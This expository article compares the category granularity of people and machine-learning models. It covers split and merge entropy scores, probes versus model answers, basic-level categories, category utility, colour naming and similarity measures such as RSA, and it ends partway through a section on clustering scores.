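# Differences in category granularity between people and learned models

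## What it means for categories to be finer, coarser or cross-cutting

A category is a set of things that a person or a machine treats as the same for some purpose. Machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from examples how to sort, predict or write, often form different categories from people. A supermarket checkout with a camera that recognises produce may distinguish Gala apples from Braeburns because their prices differ, while a shopper just writes "apples" on a list. This is a split, in which the model separates things that people put in one category. The same checkout may ring up both parsley and coriander as "fresh herbs", although a cook who needs one cannot use the other. This is a merge, in which the model combines things that people put in different categories.

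The shopper's and the checkout's categories differ in granularity, which is how finely a set of categories divides a given set of things, but neither the shopper nor the checkout has made a mistake. The checkout's categories are finer than the shopper's for apples and coarser than the cook's for herbs, so it makes little sense to call a model's categories finer or coarser than people's in general.

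A model may also group things by a different principle. Two groupings of the same things are cross-cutting when neither is a finer version of the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of image classifiers that tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. "Photos with snow" is neither a subdivision of "wolves" nor a wider class that includes all wolves.

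A category is a set of things, and a concept is the mental or learned representation a person or model uses to pick out that set. Philosophers dispute what concepts are, and Freiesleben avoids the dispute by describing what they do. Someone who has a concept can decide fairly well which things it applies to and can perform certain tasks with it. A child who has the concept of addition, for example, can solve sums she has never seen before. Two different concepts can pick out the same set. If every wolf in a photo collection stands on snow and no husky does, a rule that checks for snow will separate the wolves from the huskies exactly as a zoologist would.

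"Representation" has a more technical sense for neural networks. When a photo or a sentence enters a network, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. This list, written as a vector, is the input's representation at that layer. The vector is a point in a space with one dimension for each number, so researchers can measure the distance between two inputs. Some philosophers set stricter conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. Freiesleben requires that the part become active when instances of the concept appear, and that removing or altering it disrupt the concept's role in the model's predictions. Harding (2023) likewise requires that the system use the information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes such claims less general. In the technical sense above,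 the vector is a representation whether or not the model uses it.

### Measuring splits and merges

We can compare two sets of categories precisely if people and the model each sort the same items, putting every item in exactly one group. Mathematicians call such a sorting a partition, and here P is the people's partition and M is the model's. Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, calls one partition a refinement of another if it can be produced by splitting one or more of the other's groups. If M refines P, the model has only split human categories, and if P refines M, the model has only merged them.

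Conditional entropy measures how much of each has happened. Suppose someone draws an item at random and reveals its human category, and you must name its model category. If the human category always settles the answer, you lack no information. If it leaves two equally likely answers, you lack one bit, the amount that a single evenly balanced yes-or-no question supplies. The average shortfall over all items is the conditional entropy of M given P, written H(M|P), and it measures splits. H(P|M) reverses the game: you learn the model's category and must name the human one, and whatever you still lack measures merges. With $n$ equally likely items, $p_i$ of them in human category $i$, and $n_{ij}$ of those also in model category $j$,

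$$H(M\mid P) = -\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{n}\,\log_2\frac{n_{ij}}{p_i}$$

For H(P|M), the size of model category $j$ replaces $p_i$.

In this example, people sort eight items into {a,b,c,d} and {e,f,g,h}. The table gives both scores, in bits, for six ways a model might sort them.

| Model's groups | Splits, H(M\|P) | Merges, H(P\|M) |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b,c,d} {e,f,g,h} | 0 | 0 |
| {a,b} {c,d} {e,f} {g,h} | 1 | 0 |
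| {a,b,c,d,e,f,g,h} | 0 | 1 |
| {a,b,e,f} {c,d,g,h} | 1 | 1 |
| {a,b,c} {d} {e,f,g,h} | 0.41 | 0 |
| {a,b,c} {d,e,f,g,h} | 0.41 | 0.45 |

With the four pairs, knowing an item's human category leaves two equally likely model groups, which is one bit of splitting, while knowing its pair determines its human category. With a single model group, there is no uncertainty about the model group and one bit about the human category. With the groups {a,b,e,f} and {c,d,g,h}, there is one bit of uncertainty in each direction, because half of each human category falls in each model group. Counting categories therefore does not measure mismatch, since the model and people have two categories each in this last case.

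The two scores add up to the variation of information, which statisticians often use to compare groupings. The sum does not show whether a grouping is finer or coarser than the human one, since the four pairs and the single lump both total one bit. Researchers who trace nerve cells through stacks of brain images keep the scores separate for this reason. *Machine learning of hierarchical clustering to segment 2D and 3D images* (2013) divides the variation of information into a term for false splits and a term for false merges. In *Learning and Segmenting Dense Voxel Embeddings for 3D Neuron Reconstruction* (2019), one processing step reduced the split score from 0.1025 to 0.0276, while the merge score rose from 0.0163 to 0.0194. Unlike a neuron tracing, a human grouping of apples or herbs need not have a correct answer, so P serves here only as a reference, and a high score against it does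 not make the model wrong.

The last two rows of the table show the scores when a single item leaves its group. Splitting d off on its own gives a total of 0.41 bits, and moving it into the other group gives 0.86. Meilă defends this ordering for images, where detaching some pixels from a segment is a smaller mistake than moving them to another segment.

Two positive scores always mean that neither partition refines the other, but they do not show which categories fail to match. Suppose people sort the eight items into {a,b,c,d}, {e,f} and {g,h}, and the model sorts them into {a,b}, {c,d} and {e,f,g,h}. Both scores are 0.5. The groupings as a whole are cross-cutting, but the model has only split one human category and merged two others. In *A Split-Merge Framework for Comparing Clusterings*, Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2012) link each category in one grouping to every category it overlaps in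 the other, then examine each connected cluster of links separately. Here the links form two clusters, one a pure split and the other a pure merge. The fourth row of the table gives a single cluster that mixes splits and merges.

All of these scores depend on the items. Let a to d be photos of wolves and e to h photos of huskies. If all the wolves are on snow and all the huskies are on grass, a model that sorts by snow matches people perfectly, and both scores are zero. If half the wolves and half the huskies are on snow, both scores for the same model are one bit. The first set of photos cannot reveal this mismatch because it has no huskies on snow.

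### Where to look for a model's categories

The calculation assumes that M is known, but a model has no list of its categories, so researchers have to infer them. They can ask the model a set of questions and record its answers. They can also study its representations, either by grouping inputs whose vectors lie close together or by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. To find which distinctions affect the model's behaviour, they can alter the input or the activations and check whether the output changes.

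A model's answers can imply different categories from its internal representations. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, built about a million four-choice questions from six taxonomies and found models that recognised an anemone fish but failed to classify it as a vertebrate. Going by its answers, such a model has no category of vertebrates that includes this fish. They then tested the language component of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on text alone. Given a plant's name, it chose correctly at every level of the taxonomy in only 64% of cases, while probes on its deeper layers recovered the levels almost perfectly from the name. Part of that gap may arise because the probes were trained on the taxonomy's labels. Still, the activations differed in ways that matched the taxonomy, although the answers often did not.

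Probes can also detect a distinction inside a model that has little effect on the model's answers. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of an image that a question concerned and tested six models that take both images and text. On 83 image-question pairs, probes on each model's image encoder distinguished blurred images from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy (chance is 50%), but the models' top answers changed on only 2–11% of these pairs. Zhang picked the pairs because one model's output barely changed on them, which partly explains that model's low figure, but the other five also changed their answers on only 6–11%.

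Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found that a direction in a model's activation space can identify a parent category, such as "mammal", without having much effect on the model's answers. They computed a direction for each parent and tested whether the directions could identify an item's correct parent. Then they subtracted the direction for the correct parent, added the one for another parent, and checked whether the model now favoured the substitute. For living things in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parent in 80% of cases, but the swap worked in only 12%. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B the figures were 90% and 65%, so the gap varies a good deal between models. A failed swap shows that this direction has little effect on the answer, but the model may still use the parent category in some other way.

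Models can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing activations at the objects' positions flipped the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the same positions, but replacing the activations had no effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of a similar gap in people. Scientists can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise. The paper recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later processing changes as expected.

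So the eight items may have more than one M. A probe of a model's activations might find four pairs, which gives one bit of splitting, while the model's verbal answers match the two human categories exactly, which gives zero bits. A claim that a model splits or merges a human category is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the researcher measured the model's categories, such as in its activations or its answers.

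### Error, vagueness and values

A model's answer can differ from a label because it is less specific or because it is wrong. A model that answers "conifer" when shown a Norway spruce is less specific than the label but not incorrect, as Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*. They score an answer by its path down a taxonomy from the most general class. Precision is the share of the answer's path that lies on the correct path, and recall is the share of the correct path that the answer covers. "A mode of transport" for a train gets a precision of 1.00 because everything in it is true, and a recall of 0.75 because some detail is missing. "Neckwear" for a pith helmet gets a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.50 because part of the answer is false.

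When the model puts item d in the wrong group, the entropy scores are the same whether it misread one dark photograph or sorts by a principle that people do not share. Testing more items shows which is the case, because a misreading should disappear on clear photographs of the same thing, while a different principle will keep producing the same differences from people's groupings.

Vagueness is disagreement about where the boundary lies between categories of similar breadth. People differ over whether a stool is a chair, and one person may answer differently on different days. If a model doesn't count stools as chairs, that is not enough to show that its concept of a chair is finer or coarser than people's. It is useful to compare how much the model differs from people with how much people differ from each other.

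A person and a model can also share the same categories but have different values. A forum moderator and a model may agree on which messages are insults and still disagree about which insults to delete. Values and categories are hard to separate completely, because what people care about affects which distinctions they draw. Vegetarians, for example, have a reason that most other people lack to distinguish sweets made with gelatine from other sweets.

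Partitions are also an idealization because they put each item wholly inside one group, whereas people treat membership as a matter of degree and consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The entropy comparison can handle some of this, because Meilă's *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information* also applies the measure to soft groupings, in which an item belongs partly to several groups. A single partition also captures only one level of a hierarchy. The same person will classify a poodle as a "dog" for one question and an "animal" for another, so P depends on the question as well as the person.

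## How people settle on a level of category

"Animal", "dog" and "poodle" are all correct names for a poodle, but most people who see one say "dog". Psychologists call this middle level, the one people usually name first, the basic level. Names above it, such as "animal", are superordinate, and names below it, such as "poodle", are subordinate.

### The basic level

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) reported twelve experiments on hierarchies of everyday things, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. In one experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of named things, 20 students to each name. The researchers kept an attribute if at least six students had listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. "Furniture" ended up with no attributes. Chairs, tables and lamps averaged 7.0 attributes, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs averaged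 7.8. So you learn a good deal when told that a piece of furniture is a chair, but not much more when told that it is a kitchen chair.

For these students, the basic level for living things was bird, fish and tree. The researchers had expected it to be eagle, trout and maple, because anthropologists had found that folk names for plants and animals centre on kinds such as oak and maple. But "bird" already had 14 attributes, and eagles, sparrows and cardinals averaged only 16.

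The students' choice of names followed the same pattern. When they wrote names under colour photographs, 1,595 of their 1,618 answers were at the basic level. Even when a packet contained two kinds of the same thing, such as two kinds of chair, which only subordinate names could tell apart, 530 of 540 answers were basic. Not knowing the other names explains little of this, because other students from the same classes recognised every superordinate name and nearly all the subordinate names for man-made things, although they confused oaks with maples and made mistakes with all the fish.

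People are also faster at the basic level. Three groups of 15 students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. Correct matches took 535 milliseconds on average for basic names, 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate ones. Children also seem to start with basic categories. Three-year-olds were asked to pick the two pictures out of three that showed "the same kind of thing". They were right 99% of the time when the pair shared a basic category, such as cats, but only 55% of the time when both were just animals.

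Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognise a chair as a chair, and then infer that it is furniture or look more closely to see what kind of chair it is. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) point out in *Object Categories and Expertise* that later experiments do not fit this order. People are quicker to confirm that a penguin is a penguin than that it is a bird. Murphy and Brownell's explanation is that a category comes to mind easily when it is both informative and distinct from its neighbours. "Animal" is distinct but not very informative, while "robin" is informative but not very distinct, because robins look much like other small birds. "Bird" and "penguin" are both reasonably informative and distinct. Response times also depend on the wrong answers in the test. Checking that a dog is a retriever takes longer if the alternative is a setter than if it is a hammer. People therefore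 have a strong tendency to recognise things at the basic level first, but they do not always do so.

### Typicality and unstable boundaries

A thing's typicality is how good an example of its category people judge it to be. Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, asked 209 students to rate 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles, on a seven-point scale. When she divided the students at random into halves, the two sets of average ratings had a correlation of .97 or higher in every category. Students from the west and east coasts of the United States also agreed closely, with correlations of at least .92. Researchers have since reused the ratings to test language models.

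Those correlations compare averages over large groups, which hide individual differences. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, the average ratings of two groups of about a hundred people will correlate at .97 even if any two individuals correlate at only about .24. So the high correlations on their own do not show that one of Rosch's students had much the same idea of furniture as another. The students did agree strongly about the very best examples, with 95% of them giving the top-rated item the top score in nine of the ten categories.

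People agree less when they have to say yes or no to whether something belongs in a category. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" and asked them in two separate sessions whether the first belonged to the second. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers in both sessions. With items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers between sessions.

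Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed these answers and found that the chance of a "yes" rose with an item's typicality along a threshold curve. This fits the prediction of a prototype account, in which people store a summary of a category's usual attributes and include anything similar enough to it. Some items departed from the curve, including some whose appearance conflicts with their underlying nature. A whale's fishlike appearance, for example, makes it seem more typical of fish but has less effect on whether people call it a fish.

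The main rival to the prototype account is the exemplar account, in which people remember individual cases and compare new things with those. The two accounts predict differently structured categories. Suppose you have seen only small metal teaspoons and large wooden cooking spoons. If you store a single prototype, a medium-sized spoon that is half metal and half wood should be a good example, because it is close to the average of all your spoons. If you store exemplars, it should be a poor one, because it isn't much like any spoon you remember. Exemplar memory also keeps the two clusters separate under the one word "spoon", so a finer division remains available, whereas a single prototype loses that division by averaging.

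### Why a middle level wins

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level by cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. They acknowledged that a true probability would always favour the widest category, since a thing with any given feature is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird. To avoid this, they added up cue validities over the attributes that a category's members share, which gives a total that is no longer a probability.

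Category utility, which the psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed in 1985, handles the problem more neatly. For a category $C$ and features $f$,

$$CU(C) = P(C)\sum_f \left[P(f\mid C)^2 - P(f)^2\right]$$

$P(f)$ is the share of all things that have the feature, and $P(f\mid C)$ is the share within the category. The squares come from a guessing game. If you guess "yes, it has wings" as often as things in general have wings, you will correctly say yes with probability $P(f)^2$. If you know the category and say yes as often as its members have wings, the probability becomes $P(f\mid C)^2$. The bracket is the increase in this probability from knowing the category, and multiplying by $P(C)$ weights that increase by how common the category is.

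A small example has eight objects, two kinds each of chair, table, car and bus. Furniture and vehicles each have one feature of their own, each of the four middle categories has three, and each of the eight narrow kinds has one, for a total of 22 features. The calculation for "chair" follows.

- The furniture feature contributes 1 − 0.25 and the vehicle feature 0 − 0.25, which gives 0.5.
- The three chair features contribute 1 − 0.0625 each, and the nine features of tables, cars and buses −0.0625 each, which gives 2.25.
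- The two features of particular kinds of chair contribute 0.25 − 0.0156 each, and the other six −0.0156 each, which gives 0.375.

The sum is 3.125, and a quarter of the objects are chairs, so the utility is 0.78. The same steps give the other levels.

| Category | P(C) | Sum over features | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.5 | 1.375 | 0.69 |
| Chair | 0.25 | 3.125 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen chair | 0.125 | 3.625 | 0.45 |

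"Kitchen chair" is the most informative label for an object, but it applies to so few objects that it ranks last. The middle level ranks first here because most of the features belong to it. If the furniture and vehicle categories had three features each and the middle ones only one, "furniture" would rank first. The formula therefore derives the preferred level from how features cluster, but someone still has to decide what counts as a feature.

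Colour has no such clusters, since the shades run into each other, and yet every language divides them up. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, explain the divisions by what communication costs. A speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, and a listener hears the word and tries to work out the colour. With more words the listener can come closer, but the speaker has to make finer choices. The best vocabulary minimises

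$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;Y)$$

The first term is complexity, the number of bits the word $W$ carries about the speaker's intended meaning $M$. Suppose there are 330 equally common colours and people always use the same word for the same colour. Complexity is then one bit for two words that each cover half the colours, three bits for eight words that cover equal shares, and 8.4 bits for a separate word for every colour. The second term is accuracy, the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour $Y$ the speaker has in mind. Each meaning is spread over neighbouring shades, because people cannot confidently tell very close colours apart, so very fine words add more complexity than the gain in accuracy justifies.

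The number β sets how much weight accuracy gets relative to complexity. Each bit of complexity adds at most one bit of accuracy, so if β is 1 or less, the best vocabulary has a single word for everything. As β grows, the best vocabulary divides into more categories in a series of sudden steps. With unlimited β, every colour gets its own word.

The researchers compared these ideal systems with the names that speakers of American English and 110 languages of non-industrialised societies gave to 330 colour chips. For each language, they found the best-fitting β and measured how far its colour categories were from the ideal ones. The average distance was 0.18 (lower is better) on languages left out of the estimate of how often speakers need each colour. An earlier account, which measured complexity by counting common colour words, scored 0.47. Part of the new account's advantage came from a freer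 choice of β, but it still scored 0.21 with complexity matched to each language.

This is good evidence that colour vocabularies are efficient. It does not identify one correct level, because each language has its own β and the theory does not explain why a community makes more or fewer distinctions. The estimate of how often speakers need to refer to each colour also came from naming data, though from other languages.

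### How the level moves

A former airplane mechanic who took part in Rosch and colleagues' experiments listed many attributes for particular types of airplane, whereas most students gave a short list for airplanes. He also pictured planes from underneath, with their engines, while the others pictured them from the top or the side.

Tanaka and Taylor tested 12 such experts on dogs and 12 on birds, all with at least ten years' experience, and used each group as novices in the other's subject. In their own subject, the experts listed almost as many new features for "robin" or "collie" as for "bird" or "dog". In the other subject, they listed far fewer at the lower level, as ordinary students do. For instance, the birdwatchers listed 5.1 features per species about how it behaves, compared with the dog experts' 3.2.

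The experts also used more specific names within their own subject. Birdwatchers used subordinate names like "robin" for 74% of bird pictures, and dog experts used breed names for 40% of dog pictures. Outside their own subject, the experts used subordinate names only 21% of the time. The table gives each group's average time, in milliseconds, to confirm a correct name.

| Group and pictures | Subordinate | Basic | Superordinate |
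|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatchers, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Birdwatchers, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |

In their own subject, experts were about as fast with "robin" as with "bird". Tanaka and Taylor think experience had only made the lower level easier to use, and that the basic level had not moved down, because "dog" is still the widest category whose members look alike, for experts as for anyone else. But if the basic level is the level people prefer to use, it had moved down for the birdwatchers, at least in naming.

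They suggest that the birdwatchers went further because the point of birdwatching is to identify species, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two breeds. The chair example is consistent with this. Giving every narrow kind three features instead of one raises "kitchen chair" to 0.67, but "chair" also rises, to 0.97, and stays ahead. If the only objects around are the two chairs, "chair" drops to zero because it applies to both, while "kitchen chair" scores 0.25 even with its single feature. Similarly, a birdwatcher learns little from the word "bird", because almost everything they are looking at is a bird.

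Experts can also differ from each other in ways other than how finely they categorize. Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) asked taxonomists, landscape gardeners and park maintenance workers to sort trees. The groups sorted them very differently, each relying on properties that mattered in its own job.

The usual level can differ between communities. According to work that Tanaka and Taylor review, the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico ordinarily identify a plant as an oak or its equivalent rather than as a tree. Tzeltal children learn these narrower names before the wider ones, the reverse of the order the American students' answers would suggest. The anthropologists' level and the students' level may therefore each have been right for the people studied.

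Languages differ in how they divide household objects too. Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) asked speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese to name 60 bottles, jars and other containers. The English names made seven categories, the Spanish 15 and the Chinese five. When the same speakers sorted the containers by similarity, however, the three groups agreed much more than they had in naming. People can evidently see the same similarities between objects but divide them differently by name. The result of comparing a model with people may therefore depend on whether the comparison uses people's names for objects or their similarity judgements.

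People also make up categories when they need them. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied examples such as "things to take from your home in a fire", which might include children, cash and photograph albums. These have hardly any features in common, so category utility would be low, but the category is useful in a fire. It also cuts across the usual hierarchy, because it includes some jewellery and some documents but not all of either. Barsalou found that such categories have better and worse examples, as "fruit" and "furniture" do, but the best examples are often those that best serve the goal rather than those most like the other members. For instance, the best example of a food to eat on a diet has no calories, even though few of the foods dieters eat have none.

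### Differences between individuals

Even people of the same background disagree about cases like the bookends when they answer the same question. They may have different concepts, or they may have the same concept and think of different things at the time. Koriat and Sorka (2015) developed the second idea in *The construction of categorization judgments*. Someone deciding whether an olive is a fruit might compare it with a plum, try to remember where shops put olives, or recall that nobody puts them in fruit salad. In their model, each person draws a few such considerations from a largely shared pool and chooses the answer that most of them support.

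Chance alone then produces disagreement. Suppose 70% of the considerations favour "yes" and each person draws seven. About 13% of people will answer "no", and two people with identical knowledge will disagree 22% of the time. The model also predicts that people who give the minority answer will be slower and less sure of it, because their considerations are usually more mixed. Koriat and Sorka found both effects.

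That can't be the whole explanation, because people are more consistent with themselves over time than with each other. The students in McCloskey and Glucksberg's study agreed considerably more with their own earlier answers than with one another's. Bellezza (1984) found the same when he asked people to list members of categories twice, a week apart. The overlap was .69 between one person's two lists and .44 between different people's lists. Some of that consistency may be memory of the first session, but it probably also reflects lasting differences in what people mean by the words.

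In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count those differences. They collected judgements about the similarity and features of animals and politicians, grouped people whose answers matched, and estimated how many groups a larger sample would contain. Even common nouns had at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. Participants did not notice this variation and greatly overestimated how many others shared their view. The exact number depends on how different two sets of answers must be to count as separate meanings.

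Some of the disagreement is about which principle to group by. In an earlier study, Hampton described an animal with two zebra parents that, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. A third of the participants called it a zebra, while the others went by its looks and behaviour.

### What agreement with people can mean

Researchers often call a model "human-aligned" if its categories agree with people's, but this doesn't specify which people. Suppose a model puts robins and sparrows in separate groups, and the test contains equal numbers of each. The model then has one bit of splitting relative to the students who said "bird" and none relative to the birdwatchers.

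Researchers usually compare a model with an average over many people. This works well for typicality ratings, where averages are very stable. It works less well for groupings, because the average of several groupings may not itself be a grouping. For example, suppose three people sort an armchair, a stool and a side table. Ann puts the armchair with the stool because both are seats. Ben puts the stool with the side table because both are small and have no back. Carla puts all three together. By majority vote, the armchair goes with the stool and the stool goes with the side table, but the armchair does not go with the side table. No sorting of the three objects can meet all three conditions, so neither a model nor a person could match this average.

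A model could instead match the level of category that a particular group uses, such as birdwatchers for a field guide or people who say "bird" for a children's picture book. This gives a definite standard, but whoever runs the test has to choose the group and should say which one they chose.

The most lenient standard, which allows for vague boundaries, requires only that the model differ from people no more than people differ from each other. A model can easily pass by accident if the comparison uses averages. Suppose half of a group counts ten borderline objects as furniture and the other half counts none of them. On average, two people picked at random will disagree on five of the ten, and so will a person and a model that flips a coin for each object. The model passes, although nobody in the group answers as it does. Comparing the model with the person most similar to it reveals the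 problem, because everyone in the group has somebody who agrees with them on all ten objects, while the model's closest match will typically differ from it on about four.

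## What similarity measures can and cannot show about category level

Sorting hundreds of objects into groups takes people a long time, and a model's vectors are not already sorted into groups. Most researchers therefore compare people and models by similarity, checking how well people's judgments of which objects are alike match which objects have nearby vectors in the model. The usual method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of distances between the same objects, one from people and one from the model. A high RSA score is good evidence that people and a model arrange objects in broadly the same way, but weak evidence that they divide them into equally fine categories.

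### From choices to a score

People can rate the similarity of two objects on a scale, but one person's 5 may be another's 3. The odd-one-out task avoids this problem. A person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, so each choice identifies the most similar pair. The third object affects the level at which people compare the others. A cat and a dog go together if the third object is a spoon, because both are animals. If the third object is a lion, many people will put the cat with the lion.

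*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million such choices by 12,340 people. The choices cover 1,854 objects from the THINGS database, each shown in one photograph. The objects are basic-level categories such as dog, car and spaghetti, and the database sorts them under 27 broader categories such as animals and food, according to *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*. Because the dog category has only one photograph, the choices cannot show whether people separate poodles from collies.

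There are 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects, so the choices cover less than half a percent of them. To estimate the rest, Hebart and colleagues gave each object 66 numbers and adjusted them to predict people's choices as well as possible. The numbers turned out to describe qualities such as how colourful or animal-like an object is. Two objects are similar if they score highly on the same qualities. The human distance table is calculated from these scores and has one entry for each of the roughly 1.7 million pairs of objects.

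To build the model's table, researchers show the model the same photographs, take the vectors from one layer and compute a distance for each pair, often from the angle between the vectors. They then correlate the two tables entry by entry. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship between the two sets of distances is to a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their rank order. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are near 0 if the tables are unrelated.

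People disagree, so no model can predict every choice. Suppose 60% of people pick the nail as the odd one out from a hammer, a saw and a nail. A model that always gives the same answer to this set can be right at most 60% of the time. The average of such limits is the noise ceiling, the best score a model could be expected to reach. Hebart and colleagues estimated it at about 68%, based on how often people agreed on the same sets. Guessing would score 33%. Their model, which uses 66 numbers per object, predicted 64% of choices, nearly nine-tenths of the possible improvement over guessing. RSA scores have a similar limit, which researchers can estimate by correlating the tables of two groups of people.

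A model can come close to this ceiling and still differ from each person whose judgments were used to set it. When the same person saw a set again after 16 to 20 other sets, the ceiling rose to 86%. People were more consistent with themselves than with each other, as they are when judging category membership. In the lower ceiling, any lasting differences between people count as noise, including differences in how finely they compare animals.

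### What a high correlation can hide

This example has two categories of three objects each. In the human data, the three distances within each category are 1, 2 and 3, and objects in different categories are always 10 apart. The table below compares three imaginary models with these data.

| Model | Distances within each category, same pairs | Distances between categories | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
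| Reversed | 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Flat | 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Same order | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The reversed model puts the objects that people find most alike furthest apart within each category, and its Pearson correlation is still 0.97. The correlation is −1 if you include only distances within a category. The flat model makes no distinctions within a category but has the highest Pearson correlation of the three. The only model that orders every pair as people do has the lowest, because it places the two categories closer together. Spearman's correlation correctly ranks that model first, but is still 0.85 for the reversed model.

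The categories dominate because nine of the 15 pairs are between categories and those distances are much larger than the rest. In real data, between-category pairs make up an even larger share. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, analysed 1,283 of the THINGS objects in 20 broad categories. If those categories were equally large, only about one pair in 20 would lie within a category. About one in 400 random sets of three objects would come entirely from one category, and people must choose between members of the same category only in those sets.

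The THINGS data show how an overall score can miss finer detail. Researchers derived 49 numbers per object from an earlier version with 1.46 million choices, and 66 from a later, larger version. Overall prediction accuracy was 64.6% with the earlier version and 64.1% with the later one. But the larger dataset improved predictions of how similar people find objects within the same category, and some of the new numbers describe narrower qualities, such as being a dessert rather than just being food.

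RSA can also give higher scores to models trained on very broad categories. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained image networks to distinguish only eight classes. To create the classes, they took the vectors an existing network had computed for about a million photographs, found the three directions in which the vectors varied most, and split the photographs in half along each. On the THINGS data, a network trained on these eight classes scored higher on RSA than the same kind of network trained on the usual 1,000. It also outscored every other model they tested, including much larger ones.

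They then scored each object separately by correlating one row of the table at a time, such as the distances from a gorilla to every other object. The eight-class network did better on 82% of the rows. This scoring still does not test fine distinctions, because the row for a living thing contains its distances to 204 other living things and to 1,649 objects of other kinds. The eight-class network could have reached these scores by learning finer distinctions than its labels required, or only by separating animals, food and vehicles as sharply as people do.

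### Matching objects without labels

In RSA, the model's representation of "dog" is assumed from the start to correspond to people's, whereas Gromov-Wasserstein alignment is used to infer the correspondence from the distances within each set of representations. This is like identifying the towns on an unlabeled map by comparing the distances between them with those on a labeled map of the same towns, which works only if the two maps agree in some detail.

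The method looks for the matching Γ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between objects $i$ and $j$ in the human table, $D'_{kl}$ is the distance between objects $k$ and $l$ in the model's table, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how strongly the matching links $i$ to $k$. Each object's links have the same total strength. If the matching links people's dog to the model's object $k$ and people's cat to its object $l$, any difference between the dog-cat distance in the human table and the distance between $k$ and $l$ in the model's table adds to the sum.

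Takahashi and colleagues test fine structure by counting how often an object's strongest link is to the same object, and coarse structure by counting how often it is to any object in the same category. These counts can distinguish models with similar RSA scores. Most of the trained vision models they tested had RSA scores of about 0.4 to 0.5, but the share of objects matched correctly ranged from zero to about a fifth.

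The reversed model above shows what this method adds and where it fails. Call the objects in one category a, b and c, and suppose people's distances are 1 for a and b, 2 for a and c, and 3 for b and c, while the model's are 3, 2 and 1. Matching people's a to the model's c, and people's c to the model's a, makes every distance fit perfectly, but only b is matched to itself. The same happens in the other category, so the method correctly matches a third of the objects and all of the categories, which reveals the mismatch that RSA missed. But both categories contain the same three distances, so swapping the whole categories also fits perfectly, and then no object or category is matched correctly. Real categories are less symmetrical, though a similar confusion can arise between categories with similar internal layouts.

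The flat model would also match a third of its objects on average, because every arrangement within a category fits equally well. A low object score with a high category score therefore shows that fine structure differs, but not whether the model merges the objects or orders them differently.

The search can also settle on a matching that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Takahashi and colleagues ran it 500 times for each model from random starting points. They reported both the matching that fitted the distances best and the one with the most correct links. Picking the second uses the right answers, which favours the model, so they compared it with the best of 500 random matchings. For several models, the best-fitting matching was no better than chance, while another from the same search got about 10% of objects right. A model that scores zero may therefore still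 have human-like fine structure. The computation required also limited the study to 27 models.

### Comparing clusters

Another approach groups the model's vectors into clusters and compares these with human categories. Hierarchical clustering starts with every object on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, which produces a tree. The researcher then cuts the tree at some number of clusters and computes a score such as adjusted mutual information (AMI). With P for the human categories and M for the model's clusters, as before,

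$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I(P;M)-E}{\max\{H(P),H(M)\}-E}$$

$I(P;M)$ is the number of bits of information that knowing an object's cluster gives you about its human category. It equals $H(P)-H(P\mid M)$, the uncertainty about the category before you know the cluster minus the uncertainty after. $E$ is the $I(P;M)$ expected from random clusters of the same sizes. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

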